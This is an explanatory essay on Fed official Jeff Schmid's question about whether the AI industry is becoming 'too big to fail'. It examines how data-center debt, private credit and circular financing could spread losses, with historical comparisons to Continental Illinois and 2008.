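# Is AI becoming too big to fail? The question raised by Kansas City Fed president Jeff Schmid

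## What Schmid said and what "too big to fail" means

The Federal Reserve (the Fed) is the central bank of the United States. It sets short-term interest rates, supervises banks and watches for trouble that could spread through the financial system. On Tuesday 4 August 2026, Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked whether the AI industry was becoming "another too big to fail". People use the phrase for a firm (typically a bank) or sometimes a whole sector whose collapse would do so much damage that they expect the government to prevent it.

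The question is more about money than technology. AI companies and their suppliers are spending enormous sums on data centers (the buildings full of computers that run AI models) and on the electricity to power them. Large technology firms at first paid for most of this construction, known as the AI build-out, with their own cash, but they and their partners now borrow a growing share. The borrowers can repay if customers pay enough for AI. Otherwise somebody takes a loss, and Schmid was in effect asking how far that loss would spread.

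### The remark in Omaha

Schmid spoke in Omaha, Nebraska, at the Agricultural Economic Summit, an evening event his bank holds for people in farming and farm lending. The news that night was about interest rates. Derby (2026), in *Fed's Schmid calls for tighter monetary policy*, reported for Reuters that Schmid thought inflation was "too high" and wanted tighter policy to bring it down. Reuters reported his question about AI two days later in *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now*, an article on how several Fed officials saw the AI boom.

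In Reuters' account, Schmid began with how the industry finances itself. He saw signs that it was time to discuss this "on a macro level", meaning at the level of the whole economy, and asked, "is this industry becoming another too big to fail?" He then described a chain of commitments that starts with a data center's contract with an energy provider and extends to the community that it serves. He asked whether "that circle" was "getting too leveraged", meaning too dependent on borrowed money, and finally, "if you get a spark that starts a flame, what happens?" Reuters summarized the worry as one about linkages, through which a problem at one stage could spread to the others.

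None of this is in the text of the speech that the Kansas City Fed posted. There, AI gets a short passage as one of several causes of inflation: the build-out has raised the prices of chips, computer hardware, building materials and construction in general. The posted text has nothing on the industry's debts, and the words "too big to fail" do not occur in it. So Schmid almost certainly left his script, or was answering somebody in the room. The quotations have the false starts of unrehearsed talk, and a news flash from Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news service, has him discussing the Fed's own bond holdings, a subject that is also missing from the prepared text. No transcript of the spoken remarks appears to be public, which leaves Reuters as the authority for the wording. (The farm newsletter Pro Farmer's *Evening Report* (2026) put the speech on Wednesday, but Reuters had already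 covered it on Tuesday evening.)

Schmid asked the question aloud at a farm summit, not in a prepared speech, which usually goes through drafts and review by colleagues. We can infer from it what was on his mind, but probably not much about any settled position at his bank or at the Fed.

In his prepared text, Schmid argued that interest-rate policy should follow the overall level of prices, regardless of which goods are getting more expensive. The Fed, on this view, should neither excuse price rises in a particular sector nor direct "special attention" to them. His spoken question singled out one industry without contradicting this, because the text's argument was about inflation and the question was about financial stability, which is a separate part of the Fed's work. Someone can hold that the Fed should not raise rates to cool data-center construction and still want it to find out who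 has lent to the data centers.

The Next Web's later article *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming 'too big to fail'* set the question beside nearly $2.4 trillion of AI spending commitments by large technology companies, a warning about credit markets from the Bank for International Settlements (which is owned by the world's central banks) and the rising cost of insuring against a default by the chipmaker Nvidia. This context may be relevant, but the outlet added it, and it does not appear in the words Reuters quoted. The Next Web also described Schmid's worry as one of "scale and correlation" and said he suggested a comparison with earlier booms, but the Reuters quotations contain no such comparison.

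The two accounts also differ, more subtly, in who stands to lose. In The Next Web's circle, chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers invest in one another. The circle Schmid described includes a power company and a town. In both, one party's plans depend on another party's promise. If a power company builds a plant because a data center has promised to buy the electricity, and the data center then closes, the plant still has to be paid for. The loss may fall on the power company's owners, its lenders or its other customers, few of whom chose to invest in AI.

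Among the less careful retellings, Cyber Daily's *US government investigates whether AI investments are creating economic risk* (2026) described a few officials' comments as an investigation, which Reuters had not reported. In the words Reuters published, Schmid asked a question and did not say that AI was already too big to fail, predict a crash, or call for a rescue. His colleagues John Williams and Mary Daly, the presidents of the New York and San Francisco Feds, gave calmer or more mixed assessments in the same article. Tony's Kansas City's *KC Fed Honcho Explains AI & Interest Rate Fear* (2026) reproduced a remark about AI and data centers that Schmid made to Axios that autumn, in which he compared the economy to a seven-layer dip with "too much beans".

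### Schmid and his office

Schmid has spent most of his working life around banks. He started in 1981 as a field examiner for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the government agency that insures bank deposits and deals with failed banks (Hoover Institution, 2026). Field examiners visit banks and check whether their loans are likely to be repaid. He later became a bank president and chief executive, and led a foundation for banking education at Southern Methodist University before taking over the Kansas City Fed in August 2023. He grew up in Papillion, just outside Omaha, and said in *Remarks on the Outlook and Monetary Policy* (Schmid, 2025) that he spent much of his career as a banker in the area. His background in credit shows in his question, which is about contracts and borrowing rather than whether AI works.

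The Kansas City Fed is one of 12 regional Reserve Banks, which together with the Board of Governors in Washington make up the Federal Reserve System. *An Update on the Agricultural Economy* (Cowley, 2026) explains that the US president appoints the Board's seven members, that the Reserve Banks are "semi-independent", and that a committee of 19 decides on interest rates, with 12 voting at any one time. The governors and the head of the New York Fed always vote, while the other regional presidents take turns. Schmid had a vote in 2025 and used it late that year to oppose rate cuts, according to investingLive's *Kansas City Fed Pres. Jeffrey Schmid is speaking and says*. He had no vote in 2026 and will not have one again until 2028 (investingLive, 2026).

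A regional president without a vote still attends the rate meetings and argues there. He can also give speeches and assign his economists to study a subject. The Kansas City Fed's article *Beyond Valuations* examines the financial risks of the build-out. His staff supervise banks in a seven-state district with more than 650 community banks, so he can hear early about lenders in difficulty. But he cannot write national rules for banks, and he has no authority over technology companies or most of the investment funds that lend to them. Nor can he rescue a firm on his own, since emergency lending needs approval in Washington. Schmid told the Omaha audience that the views in the speech were his own.

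The subject had come up around the Fed before Schmid raised it. In May 2026 the Financial Advisory Roundtable, a group of outside experts who advise the New York Fed, discussed whether the very large technology firms behind the boom could one day look "too important to fail", according to the published minutes (New York Fed, 2026). The roundtable was asking about individual companies, whereas Schmid asked about an industry.

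### Who is spending, and with whose money

The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, very large cloud-computing companies such as Amazon, Alphabet (the owner of Google), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle that own or lease data centers around the world. Some use the computers mainly for their own products, and others rent out much of the capacity. The most important customers for that capacity include AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the models behind chatbots and other AI services and need far more computing power than they own. Nvidia and other chipmakers sell equipment to both groups.

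Some of these firms now invest in each other as well as buy from each other, a pattern called circular financing. Brian Judge, who directs research on finance and democracy at the University of California, Berkeley, described it in a Chinese-language essay, *金融稳定应成为美联储AI议程核心* ("Financial stability should be the core of the Fed's AI agenda") (Judge, 2026). For example, a chipmaker invests in an AI developer, which spends the money on chips, or a cloud company funds a start-up, which rents the cloud company's servers. Such deals can be sensible for both sides, but they make it hard to tell how much of the demand comes from outside this group of firms.

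Leverage, as in Schmid's phrase "too leveraged", is the use of borrowed money to own something. It enlarges both gains and losses. Suppose a company buys a data center for $100 million, using $20 million of its own money and $80 million of debt. If the building's value rises by 10 percent, the company's stake grows from $20 million to $30 million, a 50 percent gain. If the value instead falls by 10 percent, the stake shrinks to $10 million, and a 20 percent fall wipes it out. After a 30 percent fall, the building is worth $70 million, which is $10 million less than the lenders are owed. The debt has passed on to the lenders part of a loss that the company would otherwise have borne alone, and if the lenders also borrowed, the people who lent to them may lose money too.

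The lenders have also changed. Companies have traditionally borrowed from banks or sold bonds to the public, but a good part of the AI money now comes from private credit, which is lending by investment funds and insurers outside both of those channels. This has an advantage in a crisis, because a fund whose investors have committed their money for years is not exposed to the sudden withdrawals that can bring down a bank. But members of the New York Fed roundtable noted that outsiders cannot always see who the lenders are or what the loan terms are. They also reported no evidence of the complex, layered securities that did so much harm in earlier crises, though that is difficult to confirm when some of the lending is hidden from view.

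### Continental Illinois and the rescues of 2008

The phrase "too big to fail" became famous because of Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank that was the seventh-largest in the United States in the early 1980s, with about $40 billion in assets. It had grown fast by lending to business, and it had bought about $1 billion of oil and gas loans from Penn Square, a small Oklahoma City bank that had made them carelessly. Penn Square failed in July 1982, and many of the loans went bad. Continental's funding was also vulnerable because it relied on very large short-term deposits, many of them from abroad, and the FDIC then insured only the first $100,000 of each depositor's money. When rumors of bankruptcy spread in May 1984, the big depositors withdrew billions of dollars within days.

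Regulators feared that Continental's failure could bring down other banks. Nearly 2,300 banks kept money there, and for some of them the sum was larger than their entire capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. On 17 May the FDIC and a group of commercial banks put in $2 billion, the Fed promised to lend whatever the bank needed to meet withdrawals, and the FDIC guaranteed all depositors and general creditors, however large. That summer the FDIC took about 80 percent of the ownership and replaced the top managers. The shareholders ended up with nothing, and the FDIC lost about $1.1 billion.

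In September 1984 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, told a congressional committee that regulators would not let the 11 largest banks fail in a way that cost their depositors money. Congressman Stewart McKinney replied that there was a new kind of bank, called "too big to fail". He meant it as a complaint, because small banks still had to persuade large depositors that they were safe, while the biggest could in effect offer a government guarantee for nothing.

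How much damage Continental's collapse would have done is still debatable. Congressional staff later examined other banks' exposures and found that none would have become insolvent if they had lost 10 cents of every uninsured dollar, but 27 would have if they had lost 60 cents. That many insolvencies would have been serious, but much less severe than what people feared in May 1984. Regulators had only a few days to decide and could not have known this.

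In 2008 the same problem returned on a much larger scale, much of it outside ordinary banks. In March the Fed lent about $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase take over Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank. In September the government let a larger investment bank, Lehman Brothers, go bankrupt. A money-market fund that held Lehman's debt could no longer pay its investors in full, investors rushed to withdraw from similar funds, and lending between financial firms largely stopped. The day after Lehman's bankruptcy the Fed agreed to lend $85 billion to AIG, an insurance company that had promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage securities and could not pay. In October Congress authorized $700 billion for a general rescue, and the Treasury began by committing $125 billion to nine of the largest banks. Some of the money later went to General Motors and Chrysler, which were not financial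 firms.

AIG shows why size is an imperfect guide. The insurer was large, but officials were frightened because of the firms that depended on its promises. A huge company with few creditors can fail without hurting many people besides its owners.

Fed officials kept using the phrase "too big to fail" after 2008, though The Next Web described it as "last heard in the 2008 crisis". In 2017 Neel Kashkari, president of the Minneapolis Fed and a former manager of the 2008 rescue fund, was still saying that the biggest banks were too big to fail, as investingLive's *Comments from Kashkari* (2017) noted. Schmid's remarks in August 2026 were new in that they applied the phrase to the AI industry.

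### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who calls a firm too big to fail may be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

- **The damage claim:** the firm's failure would badly hurt the wider economy, including people who had no dealings with it.
- **The rescue claim:** because of that damage, the government would step in.
- **The moral hazard claim:** because owners, managers or lenders expect the government to step in, they take more risk than they otherwise would.

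A failure can hurt the economy very badly without the government stepping in, as happened with Lehman. A rescue also doesn't prove how large the damage would have been, judging by the later arithmetic on Continental. The damage depends on who owes money to whom and what creditors would do if the payments stopped. A rescue depends on whether officials have the legal authority and the money to act, and whether voters would put up with it.

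Moral hazard is a term from insurance, where someone with full cover against theft may become careless about locking the door. In lending, it works through the interest rate. Suppose a lender thinks a company has a 10 percent chance of defaulting within a year, and that a default would wipe out half of the loan. Its expected loss is 5 percent, so it will charge roughly 5 percentage points more than it would charge a safe borrower. Now suppose the lender also believes that the government would cover the loss in four out of five such defaults. The expected loss drops to 1 percent, and the company can borrow at a rate about 4 points lower, although its business is exactly as risky as before. It will probably borrow more and build more. The lender's belief is enough to lower the rate, even if nobody behaves dishonestly and no rescue ever takes place.

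The Continental case also shows that moral hazard tends to arise among creditors. The shareholders lost everything and the senior managers lost their jobs, so neither group had much reason to want a repeat. The large depositors and other creditors got all their money back. They could have restrained the bank by charging more or lending less, and after 1984 they had less reason to do so. For AI, then, showing that shareholders could lose heavily would not be enough to rule out moral hazard. It would also matter whether lenders expect to be paid whatever happens.

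Schmid's reported words mostly concern the damage claim, since the circle, the leverage and the spark are all about how a loss would spread. He is not reported to have said anything about rescues, although the phrase "too big to fail" readily brings them to mind. Judge was more explicit, writing that if short-term funding markets froze, the Fed would come under great pressure to guarantee data-center debt and the non-bank firms that hold it. Officials could still resist that pressure.

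Schmid asked about an industry, which complicates the question because an industry has no single set of accounts and cannot go bankrupt the way Continental nearly did. If one AI developer collapsed, its rivals might take over its customers and computers, with little effect on the economy. It would be harder if many firms got into trouble together because they were all counting on the same future revenue. The losses could then be large even if no single company were too big to fail, and a government that wanted to help would first have to decide which companies to save.

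## The case that AI finance has become a risk to the whole economy

Schmid sees economic benefits in AI, which is compatible with worrying about how companies are paying for it. In February 2026, six months before Omaha, he told business leaders in Albuquerque that the country would "need elements of AI to bolster the lower workforce numbers", because retirements and tougher immigration policy were shrinking the supply of workers. Garcia (2026), in *Fed's Schmid tells Albuquerque leaders AI could 'bolster' workforce*, also reported that he counted AI-related investment among the reasons the economy had started the year with momentum.

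His words in Omaha contain part of a longer argument, which economists inside and outside the Fed were also making in 2026. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. AI investment is now so large that a sudden stop would slow the whole US economy.
2. A few very large companies dominate it.
3. Contracts tie these companies to one another and to their suppliers, so trouble at one soon becomes trouble at the next.
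4. They are paying with more and more borrowed money, and the repayments fall due whether or not the revenue has arrived.
5. One failure could therefore cause losses for people and institutions that never chose to invest in AI.

Schmid's reported remarks mainly concern the contracts and the borrowing. Brian Judge, the Berkeley researcher, comes closest to making the whole argument. His essay was published in English under several headlines, including *The AI Threat to Financial Stability* (2026) and *Brian Judge homes in on the growing mismatch*. One version is dated 2 August, two days before Schmid spoke, so Judge was probably not responding to him.

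### A large sector with a few large companies

The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the AI build-out will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That averages 3.63 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) per year, according to *The $10 trillion question*, a Brookings podcast episode about his paper. It would be a larger share of GDP than electricity, railroads, interstate highways or the internet required, according to *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* (Schneider 2026, Reuters).

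Spending on this scale supports the economy while it lasts. Susan Collins, president of the Boston Fed, said in October 2026 that AI investment was helping the economy keep growing despite higher borrowing costs, but that it "remains to be seen" whether the pace would continue. The Next Web's *The Fed can’t agree on how worried to be* concluded that a sudden slowdown could hurt the whole economy as well as technology shares.

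As a rough estimate, if investment worth 3.6 percent of GDP halved within a year, demand would fall by 1.8 percent of GDP before any borrower had missed a payment. American output would fall by less, because many of the chips come from abroad, but the drop could still turn an ordinary year of growth into a very weak one.

All of this would be true even if the companies had no debts. A collapse in investment can cause a recession without causing a financial crisis, so the size of AI investment alone doesn't show that AI finance is a risk to the whole economy.

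The New York Fed's Financial Advisory Roundtable devoted its whole meeting of 15 May 2026 to AI investment, almost twelve weeks before Schmid's speech. The New York Fed's *Financial Advisory Roundtable* page lists members from universities such as MIT and Princeton and from firms such as JP Morgan, Citi and Vanguard. According to the New York Fed's *Minutes of the May 15, 2026, Financial Advisory Roundtable (FAR) Meeting* (2026), the first item was how to assess the risks when a few large technology firms account for so much AI financing. That item ended with the question "Where is the leverage actually sitting?" Joanna Welsh of Citadel, an investment firm, surveyed the sources of the money, and William English of Yale reviewed the risks to the financial system.

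At this meeting, members raised the question of firms "too important to fail", but the minutes include no answer and no company names. John Williams, the New York Fed's president, chaired the meeting and was still among the calmer officials Reuters quoted in August, so we shouldn't read the discussion as an alarm. But it shows that Schmid's question was not eccentric, because people who advise the Fed had asked something very similar in a more formal setting and with more time to think.

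The members also distinguished hyperscalers, for which AI is one business among several, from "pure-play" AI companies, which do little else and need a lot of capital to establish or defend their position. A hyperscaler can cover a failed AI project with profits from advertising, retail or ordinary cloud services, but a pure-play company has no such profits to draw on. If a pure-play company fails and its main suppliers and investors are the same few hyperscalers and chipmakers, those firms will take the first losses.

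Concentration also affects the public through the stock market. In October 2025, the Bank of England's *All chips in!* noted that AI companies made up a growing share of US stock indices, and that their high prices had helped push some valuation measures close to their dot-com peak. Anyone whose pension follows an index owns these shares, usually without having chosen them. The shares may also be volatile. *Is the AI Boom Volatility-Biased Technological Change?*, a working paper from Schmid's bank, finds the boom concentrated in the most volatile sectors of the US economy and warns that it could keep volatility high.

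### Contracts and borrowed money

A stock-market fall mostly hurts shareholders, who took the risk in return for possible gains. The case that AI finance endangers the whole economy depends more on what AI companies have promised each other and their lenders.

One such arrangement discussed at the roundtable is the anchor-tenant model. A developer builds a data center because one big customer has signed a long lease, and the lender expects to be repaid from that customer's rent. The loan is then about as safe as the tenant. If twenty lenders each finance a project with the same tenant, they have in effect all lent to one company, though each may think of its loan as a property loan.

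Judge describes another arrangement, in which Nvidia backs "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that rent out AI computing power. They have little capital of their own, and Judge writes that Nvidia's backing lets them raise private financing on attractive terms. While business is good, the neocloud gets its loan, the lender has a strong company behind the loan, and Nvidia sells more chips. In a downturn, though, Nvidia could have to honor its promises just as its customers stopped ordering. Bankers call this wrong-way risk, meaning that a guarantor is weakest when somebody needs the guarantee. Nvidia is very profitable and could probably absorb the failure of one neocloud. Many failures at once would be harder to absorb, and neoclouds would tend to fail together because they sell much the same service.

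Judge adds that private credit funds often lend to projects affiliated with their own sponsors. A lender with its own interest in a project going ahead has less reason to scrutinize it.

The borrowing is fairly new. Members of the roundtable noted that, as spending outran cash, the hyperscalers were selling more bonds (some in currencies other than the dollar), drawing on bank credit lines, and using structures that keep debt off their balance sheets. The Dallas Fed wrote in February 2026 that AI had "only recently burst forth" in US bond markets, after driving investment for several years. The summary of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper, Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout*, warns that the debt structures increasingly mask the real risk.

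Debt matters here because the repayment schedule is fixed, while future revenue is uncertain. According to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, a wave of debt-financed spending "is predicated on returns that have not yet materialized". Judge centers his essay on this mismatch, arguing that a data center can be busy and useful and still fail to pay its lenders.

A data center can default on its loans even if its technology works and it attracts customers. Suppose that each year it takes in $150 million, spends $40 million on power and staff, and owes its lenders $100 million, leaving $10 million to spare. If competition then pushes the price of computing down by 20 percent, revenue falls to $120 million even with every machine still in use. After paying for power and staff, the data center has only $80 million left, so it can't pay its lenders in full and defaults.

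The lenders can then seize the data center, but it may not be worth much. Judge writes that chips make up roughly half the cost and are effectively unusable after three to five years. Suppose a data center cost $10 billion, half of it for chips, and the owner is repaying an $8 billion loan evenly over 15 years. After four years, the lenders are still owed about $5.9 billion. If the chips are worthless by then, the rest of the data center cost only $5 billion when new. The lenders are in a much better position if chips last longer than Judge says and can still earn good money after six or seven years. They would also be safer with a shorter loan or a tenant who has to keep paying.

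The Kansas City Fed bulletin *Beyond Valuations: Long-Term Financial Risks from the AI Build-Out* argues that the risks extend beyond short-term distortions and may include significant long-term structural shifts. The short-term risk investors usually fear is a "disorderly repricing", in which asset prices drop quickly and everyone tries to sell at once. A fall in overpriced shares is painful but corrects the original mistake, while a change in who borrows, who lends and what secures the loans can outlast any correction in prices. The move from companies' own cash to bonds and private credit would be a change of this kind. On this view, a fall in AI shares would not by itself make the financial system safe again.

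### How the damage could reach everyone else

The Chicago Fed has described how trouble in one industry could spread to the banks. If software companies came under strain and could not keep up their spending on computing, semiconductor makers, energy companies and data centers would lose income, and some would struggle to repay their bank loans. Banks probably also have exposure that is harder to see, because they lend to private credit firms and investment funds that put money into AI. The Chicago Fed presents this as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely event that would do great harm. It also reports that late payments are about as common on bank loans to AI-adjacent industries as on bank loans overall. This is reassuring about the present, but it is weak evidence about what happens when a boom ends, since borrowers rarely fall behind while new money is easy to get.

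Judge expects the worst damage to come through credit markets, in a run like the one of 2007. It would start with doubts about the quality of some AI debt. Short-term lenders to the holders of that debt would decline to renew their loans, and the holders would have to raise cash by selling assets into a falling market. Those sales would push prices down further, which would make other lenders doubt other borrowers. Some of these borrowers might have nothing to do with AI and simply own the same assets that others had to sell in a hurry.

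Judge's run could happen only if somebody in the chain is paying for long-lived data centers with money that lenders can soon withdraw. The risk therefore depends more on where lenders got their own funds than on the total amount of AI debt. Private credit funds with long-committed money can wait out a panic, but funds that rely on short-term bank credit may not be able to. An August article in Fortune (2026) warned of a financial vulnerability that the Fed had failed to understand. The agenda for the advisers' roundtable included the question of how market stress would affect long-term AI investments funded by short-term capital, but the minutes contain no estimate of how much of this funding exists. Judge's run is therefore plausible, but its probability is unknown.

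The build-out can also affect other people without any default, by raising interest rates. Schmid appeared with Collins and Tom Barkin, president of the Richmond Fed, at a conference on rural investment in Asheville, North Carolina, on 1 October 2026. *The Fed's long-term interest rate problem* (Brown and Irwin, 2026), published by Axios, reported that Schmid saw "some friction" among long-term borrowers and pointed to apartment building and commercial lending. Barkin connected the rise in rates with AI, saying it was not surprising that rates went up given a "trillion-dollar AI buildout". Data-center builders and apartment builders are competing for the same pool of savings, and the data-center builders seem willing to pay more.

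Schmid also made his remark about the seven-layer dip here, while discussing how hard it is to tell strong demand apart from inflation caused by short supply. He said a good dip has its layers in balance, but AI and data centers had put in too many beans. The image describes an economy in which one kind of spending has outgrown the others. This is a separate point from his question about "too big to fail", though an economy that leans heavily on one kind of spending has more to lose if that spending stops.

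Schmid also discussed AI in terms of prices in *The Economic Outlook, Monetary Policy and Payments* (2026), a November speech at a conference for credit union managers in Hawaii. EconoTimes' *Kansas City Fed President Jeff Schmid Says Inflation Remains Too High* reported that he cited AI infrastructure, along with oil, tariffs and health care costs, in discussing inflation. The Fed's preferred measure of inflation was then 3.6 percent, against a target of 2 percent. His reported comments on AI after August thus support the case that the build-out is pushing up prices more than the case that its debts are dangerous.

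The two concerns could conflict, however, as *Liberty Street Economics* described in May. Higher inflation could lower the prices of assets whose value depends on distant productivity gains, causing financial stress before those gains arrive. But if the Fed protects financial stability, it lets inflationary pressure build. The gap between what investors expect of AI and what it delivers now contributes to both problems.

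The roundtable's discussion suggests that this bind could be worse than it looks. Members saw reasons higher rates might sharply reduce AI investment, since so much of it now depends on debt and high share prices. They also saw reasons it might hardly respond, because companies may keep investing to protect their market position and the strongest can do so without outside credit. If AI investment hardly responds, the Fed would have to raise rates further to reduce total spending by the same amount, and home buyers, farmers and small businesses would do most of the cutting back. Weaker AI borrowers would also be in trouble, because they would have to refinance their debts at the higher rates while the strongest companies kept building.

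### Will data-center debt pass mortgage debt?

Judge goes well beyond the Fed officials. He writes that the US financial system and asset markets "have become a one-way bet on AI", and that, if current trends continue, the debt on AI data centers will exceed mortgage debt before the end of the decade.

The first claim is partly rhetorical. Many investors would probably lose money at the same time if AI disappointed, because AI companies weigh heavily in stock indices. But "the financial system" also includes many loans for houses, cars and ordinary businesses. Even within AI, a bond from a hyperscaler with several profitable businesses carries different risks from a loan to a neocloud.

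The claim about mortgages is more precise, so we can test it. American households owed roughly $13 trillion on their mortgages at the end of 2025, according to the New York Fed's quarterly count. Judge gives no figure for data-center debt today, and any figure would depend on which leases and guarantees count as debt, so we can try several. If the debt is *D* trillion dollars in the middle of 2026, it would need to grow at a yearly rate of (13/*D*)^(1/4.5) − 1 to reach $13 trillion by the end of 2030, four and a half years later.

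| AI data-center debt in mid-2026 | Growth needed per year | Average net new borrowing per year |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 106% | $2.8 trillion |
| $1 trillion | 77% | $2.7 trillion |
| $2 trillion | 52% | $2.4 trillion |
| $3 trillion | 39% | $2.2 trillion |

These numbers favor Judge's argument because they include no growth in mortgage debt and exclude commercial mortgages.

Even on the most favorable starting figure in the table, data-center owners would have to add $2.2 trillion of debt every year to meet the debt projection, as the last column shows. That is far more than they would be spending, since Van Nieuwerburgh's projection implies about $1.3 trillion of AI investment per year, including what companies pay for in cash. If they borrowed all of his $10.3 trillion and repaid nothing until 2032, they would still owe less than American households owe on their homes now. The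 debt projection may come from its growth rate, because 77 percent is not absurd for a young market. A debt of $1 trillion that doubled every year would pass $13 trillion in less than four years.

Judge's projection is very probably wrong unless the build-out turns out to be much bigger than Van Nieuwerburgh expects. A weaker version might well be right, in which AI becomes a bigger source of new borrowing than housing but its total debt stays far smaller. If mortgage debt grows by 3 percent a year, households add about $400 billion to it annually. If AI companies invest Van Nieuwerburgh's average amount each year and borrow half of it, they take on about $640 billion a year before repayments.

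Judge's main argument still holds after the correction, since it needs only lenders who cannot wait and a mismatch between uncertain revenue and fixed repayments. Continental Illinois frightened regulators with about $40 billion in assets. Judge is less convincing when he ends by calling the future a coin-flip between financial instability and a "biblical employment shock", which he expects if AI does earn enough to service its debts. AI might earn enough to repay most of its lenders while some of the weaker ones fail, and it might change jobs slowly enough for people to adjust. Judge doesn't explain why he leaves out that possibility.

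## The case that an AI downturn could be absorbed

People who are less worried about AI finance mostly accept that investors could lose a great deal of money, but they doubt the losses would turn into a financial crisis. The main borrowers earn large profits, so they could probably keep paying their debts through a few bad years. Much of the loss would also be in lower share prices, which do less damage than failing lenders.

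Suppose a saver owns $100,000 of AI shares and the price halves. She is $50,000 poorer, but she can still pay everyone she owes. Now suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans, funded by $90 billion of deposits and $10 billion of its owners' money. If it loses 12 percent of the loans, it can no longer repay all its depositors. They have good reason to withdraw their money before others do, healthy businesses lose their credit lines, and people start to worry about similar banks.

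A fall in share prices still hurts the economy. Estimates vary, but a common one is that people cut their yearly spending by about 3 cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose. If American households lost $10 trillion, they would spend about $300 billion less, or a little under 1 percent of GDP. If AI investment halved at the same time, which could subtract up to 1.8 percent of GDP, a recession would be very likely. Those who think the economy could absorb this expect that banks would keep lending and the Fed could cut interest rates, though with inflation well above target it might cut less than it would like.

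Four Fed officials have given reasons for thinking this way. Their reasons differ, and three of the four attached warnings of their own.

### Williams on the earnings of the big borrowers

John Williams told Reuters on 31 July 2026, four days before Schmid's speech, "I don't see this as a bubble kind of situation." He said investors were trying to work out how large the benefits of AI will be, a problem he called "almost intractable", and that prices will be volatile as their estimates change. He acknowledged that borrowing had increased, but said that companies with high earnings were managing it and that he was "not as worried" about leverage "right now".

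A November study of ten large technology companies by St. Louis Fed economists provides some of the best evidence for Williams's view. According to EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026), the companies' debt fell from nearly 30 percent of their assets in 2023 to roughly 25 percent in early 2026, compared with about 34 percent at other listed US companies. Their operating income was 25 percent of assets, nearly twice the share at other firms. The chipmakers among them brought in about $41 billion a quarter from their operations, invested $23 billion and were paying off debt.

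The data-center builders in the study had less cash to spare. From late 2024 to mid-2026, their operating cash flow, the money their business brings in before investment, averaged $197.5 billion a quarter, and they invested $196.4 billion. They also borrowed about $30 billion a quarter after repayments, compared with $3 billion in an earlier period that ended in 2018.

Despite this apparent sharp turn toward debt, the companies as a group borrowed roughly what they paid to shareholders and saved. They paid shareholders 13.6 percent of their cash flow, or about $27 billion a quarter, and added another $4 billion or so to their cash. They could have covered all their investment themselves by stopping dividends and share buybacks, which is a much safer position than needing a new loan to finish a half-built project.

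This may no longer be true. In the paper published by Brookings, Van Nieuwerburgh puts the 2025 capital spending of five hyperscalers (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) at over $400 billion, roughly four times what they spent in 2020. He expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026 and to overtake their combined operating cash flow for the first time. Even canceling every payout would then leave a shortfall. His figures don't match the St. Louis ones exactly because the St. Louis economists include more companies and evidently use a broader measure of investment. A group average can also hide a cash shortage at one company when another has plenty. And the St. Louis economists left out future lease and purchase commitments, so the fall in the debt ratio is less reassuring than it looks.

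Williams is probably right about the strongest companies. His argument is weaker for the borrowers who depend on them.

### Daly and Cook on plans that nobody has built

On 5 August, the day after Schmid spoke, Mary Daly said that anyone who looked only at the amount of AI investment and how fast it was growing could easily find it "very worrisome". She was reassured that many of the commitments were still only announcements. A shakeout is harder to recover from when it leaves stranded assets, such as half-empty data centers that can no longer earn back what they cost. A company that drops a plan before construction starts loses little more than what it spent on land, permits and design.

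Even after construction begins, the owner of an AI data center may be able to avoid most of the spending by stopping. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a typical 200-megawatt AI campus costs about $8.2 billion, made up of $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. Because the equipment goes in late, an owner who stopped once the building and power supply were finished would have spent $2.6 billion and could in principle avoid the other $5.6 billion, unless it had already ordered the chips. Once a data center is finished, though, the large share spent on equipment is bad for its lenders, because chips age quickly.

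Daly was less comfortable with the growth of borrowing. She wanted the Fed to build a "dashboard" of what could end this boom, instead of watching for a repeat of 2008.

Lisa Cook, a Fed governor who chairs the Board's Committee on Financial Stability, said at Stanford on 27 May that companies had announced more than $1.5 trillion in data-center plans and had carried out only a small portion of them (Cook, 2026, *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*). But she was making a point about inflation. Plans on that scale meant a lot of demand still to come, when chips, electricity and some construction trades were already getting more expensive.

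Cook and Daly thus drew different and conflicting lessons from the same fact. Canceling projects protects lenders from stranded assets, but it also removes spending that builders, chipmakers and power companies were counting on. Unbuilt plans are therefore a good reason to expect fewer bad loans, but they give us little reason to expect a mild recession.

Cook said that even if very ambitious projections for AI investment and borrowing came true, total leverage would be unlikely to return to its pre-2008 peak. The Fed's May 2026 survey of the financial system supports her starting point. Total business and household debt was still falling relative to GDP, according to the summary in Orrick's *Fed releases its semiannual Financial Stability Report* (2026).

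A rough calculation also supports her. American households and nonfinancial businesses owed about 170 percent of GDP at the peak and owe roughly 140 percent now. If companies borrowed all the money for the AI investment Van Nieuwerburgh projects, about 3.6 percent of GDP a year, while all other debt grew in line with the economy, their combined debt-to-GDP ratio would rise by at most 3.6 percentage points a year. It would take more than eight years to return to its peak.

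But total debt may be the wrong thing to measure, because a dangerous pocket of debt can form while the national total looks fine. Subprime mortgages, the risky home loans at the center of the 2008 crisis, came to about $1.3 trillion in 2007, less than a tenth of GDP. They did so much harm because of who held them and how those holders had funded themselves. The Fed now puts outstanding public debt for advanced computing at more than $1.1 trillion. Most of the recent borrowers are far stronger than subprime households were, so the similar size doesn't mean a similar crisis.

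In the same speech, Cook also noted that smaller developers were borrowing from private debt funds and asset-backed credit markets, and that a sustained debt boom "could eventually represent a financial-stability concern". She had been more specific at Georgetown University the previous November, when she discussed private credit after several bankruptcies in the car industry. Treasury Today's *Fed governors explore AI financial-stability risk* (2025) quoted her as saying that such cases become more likely when exposures are hard to see, a sector is growing rapidly, and its lending arrangements have not been through a full credit cycle. Data-center lending in 2026 meets all three conditions.

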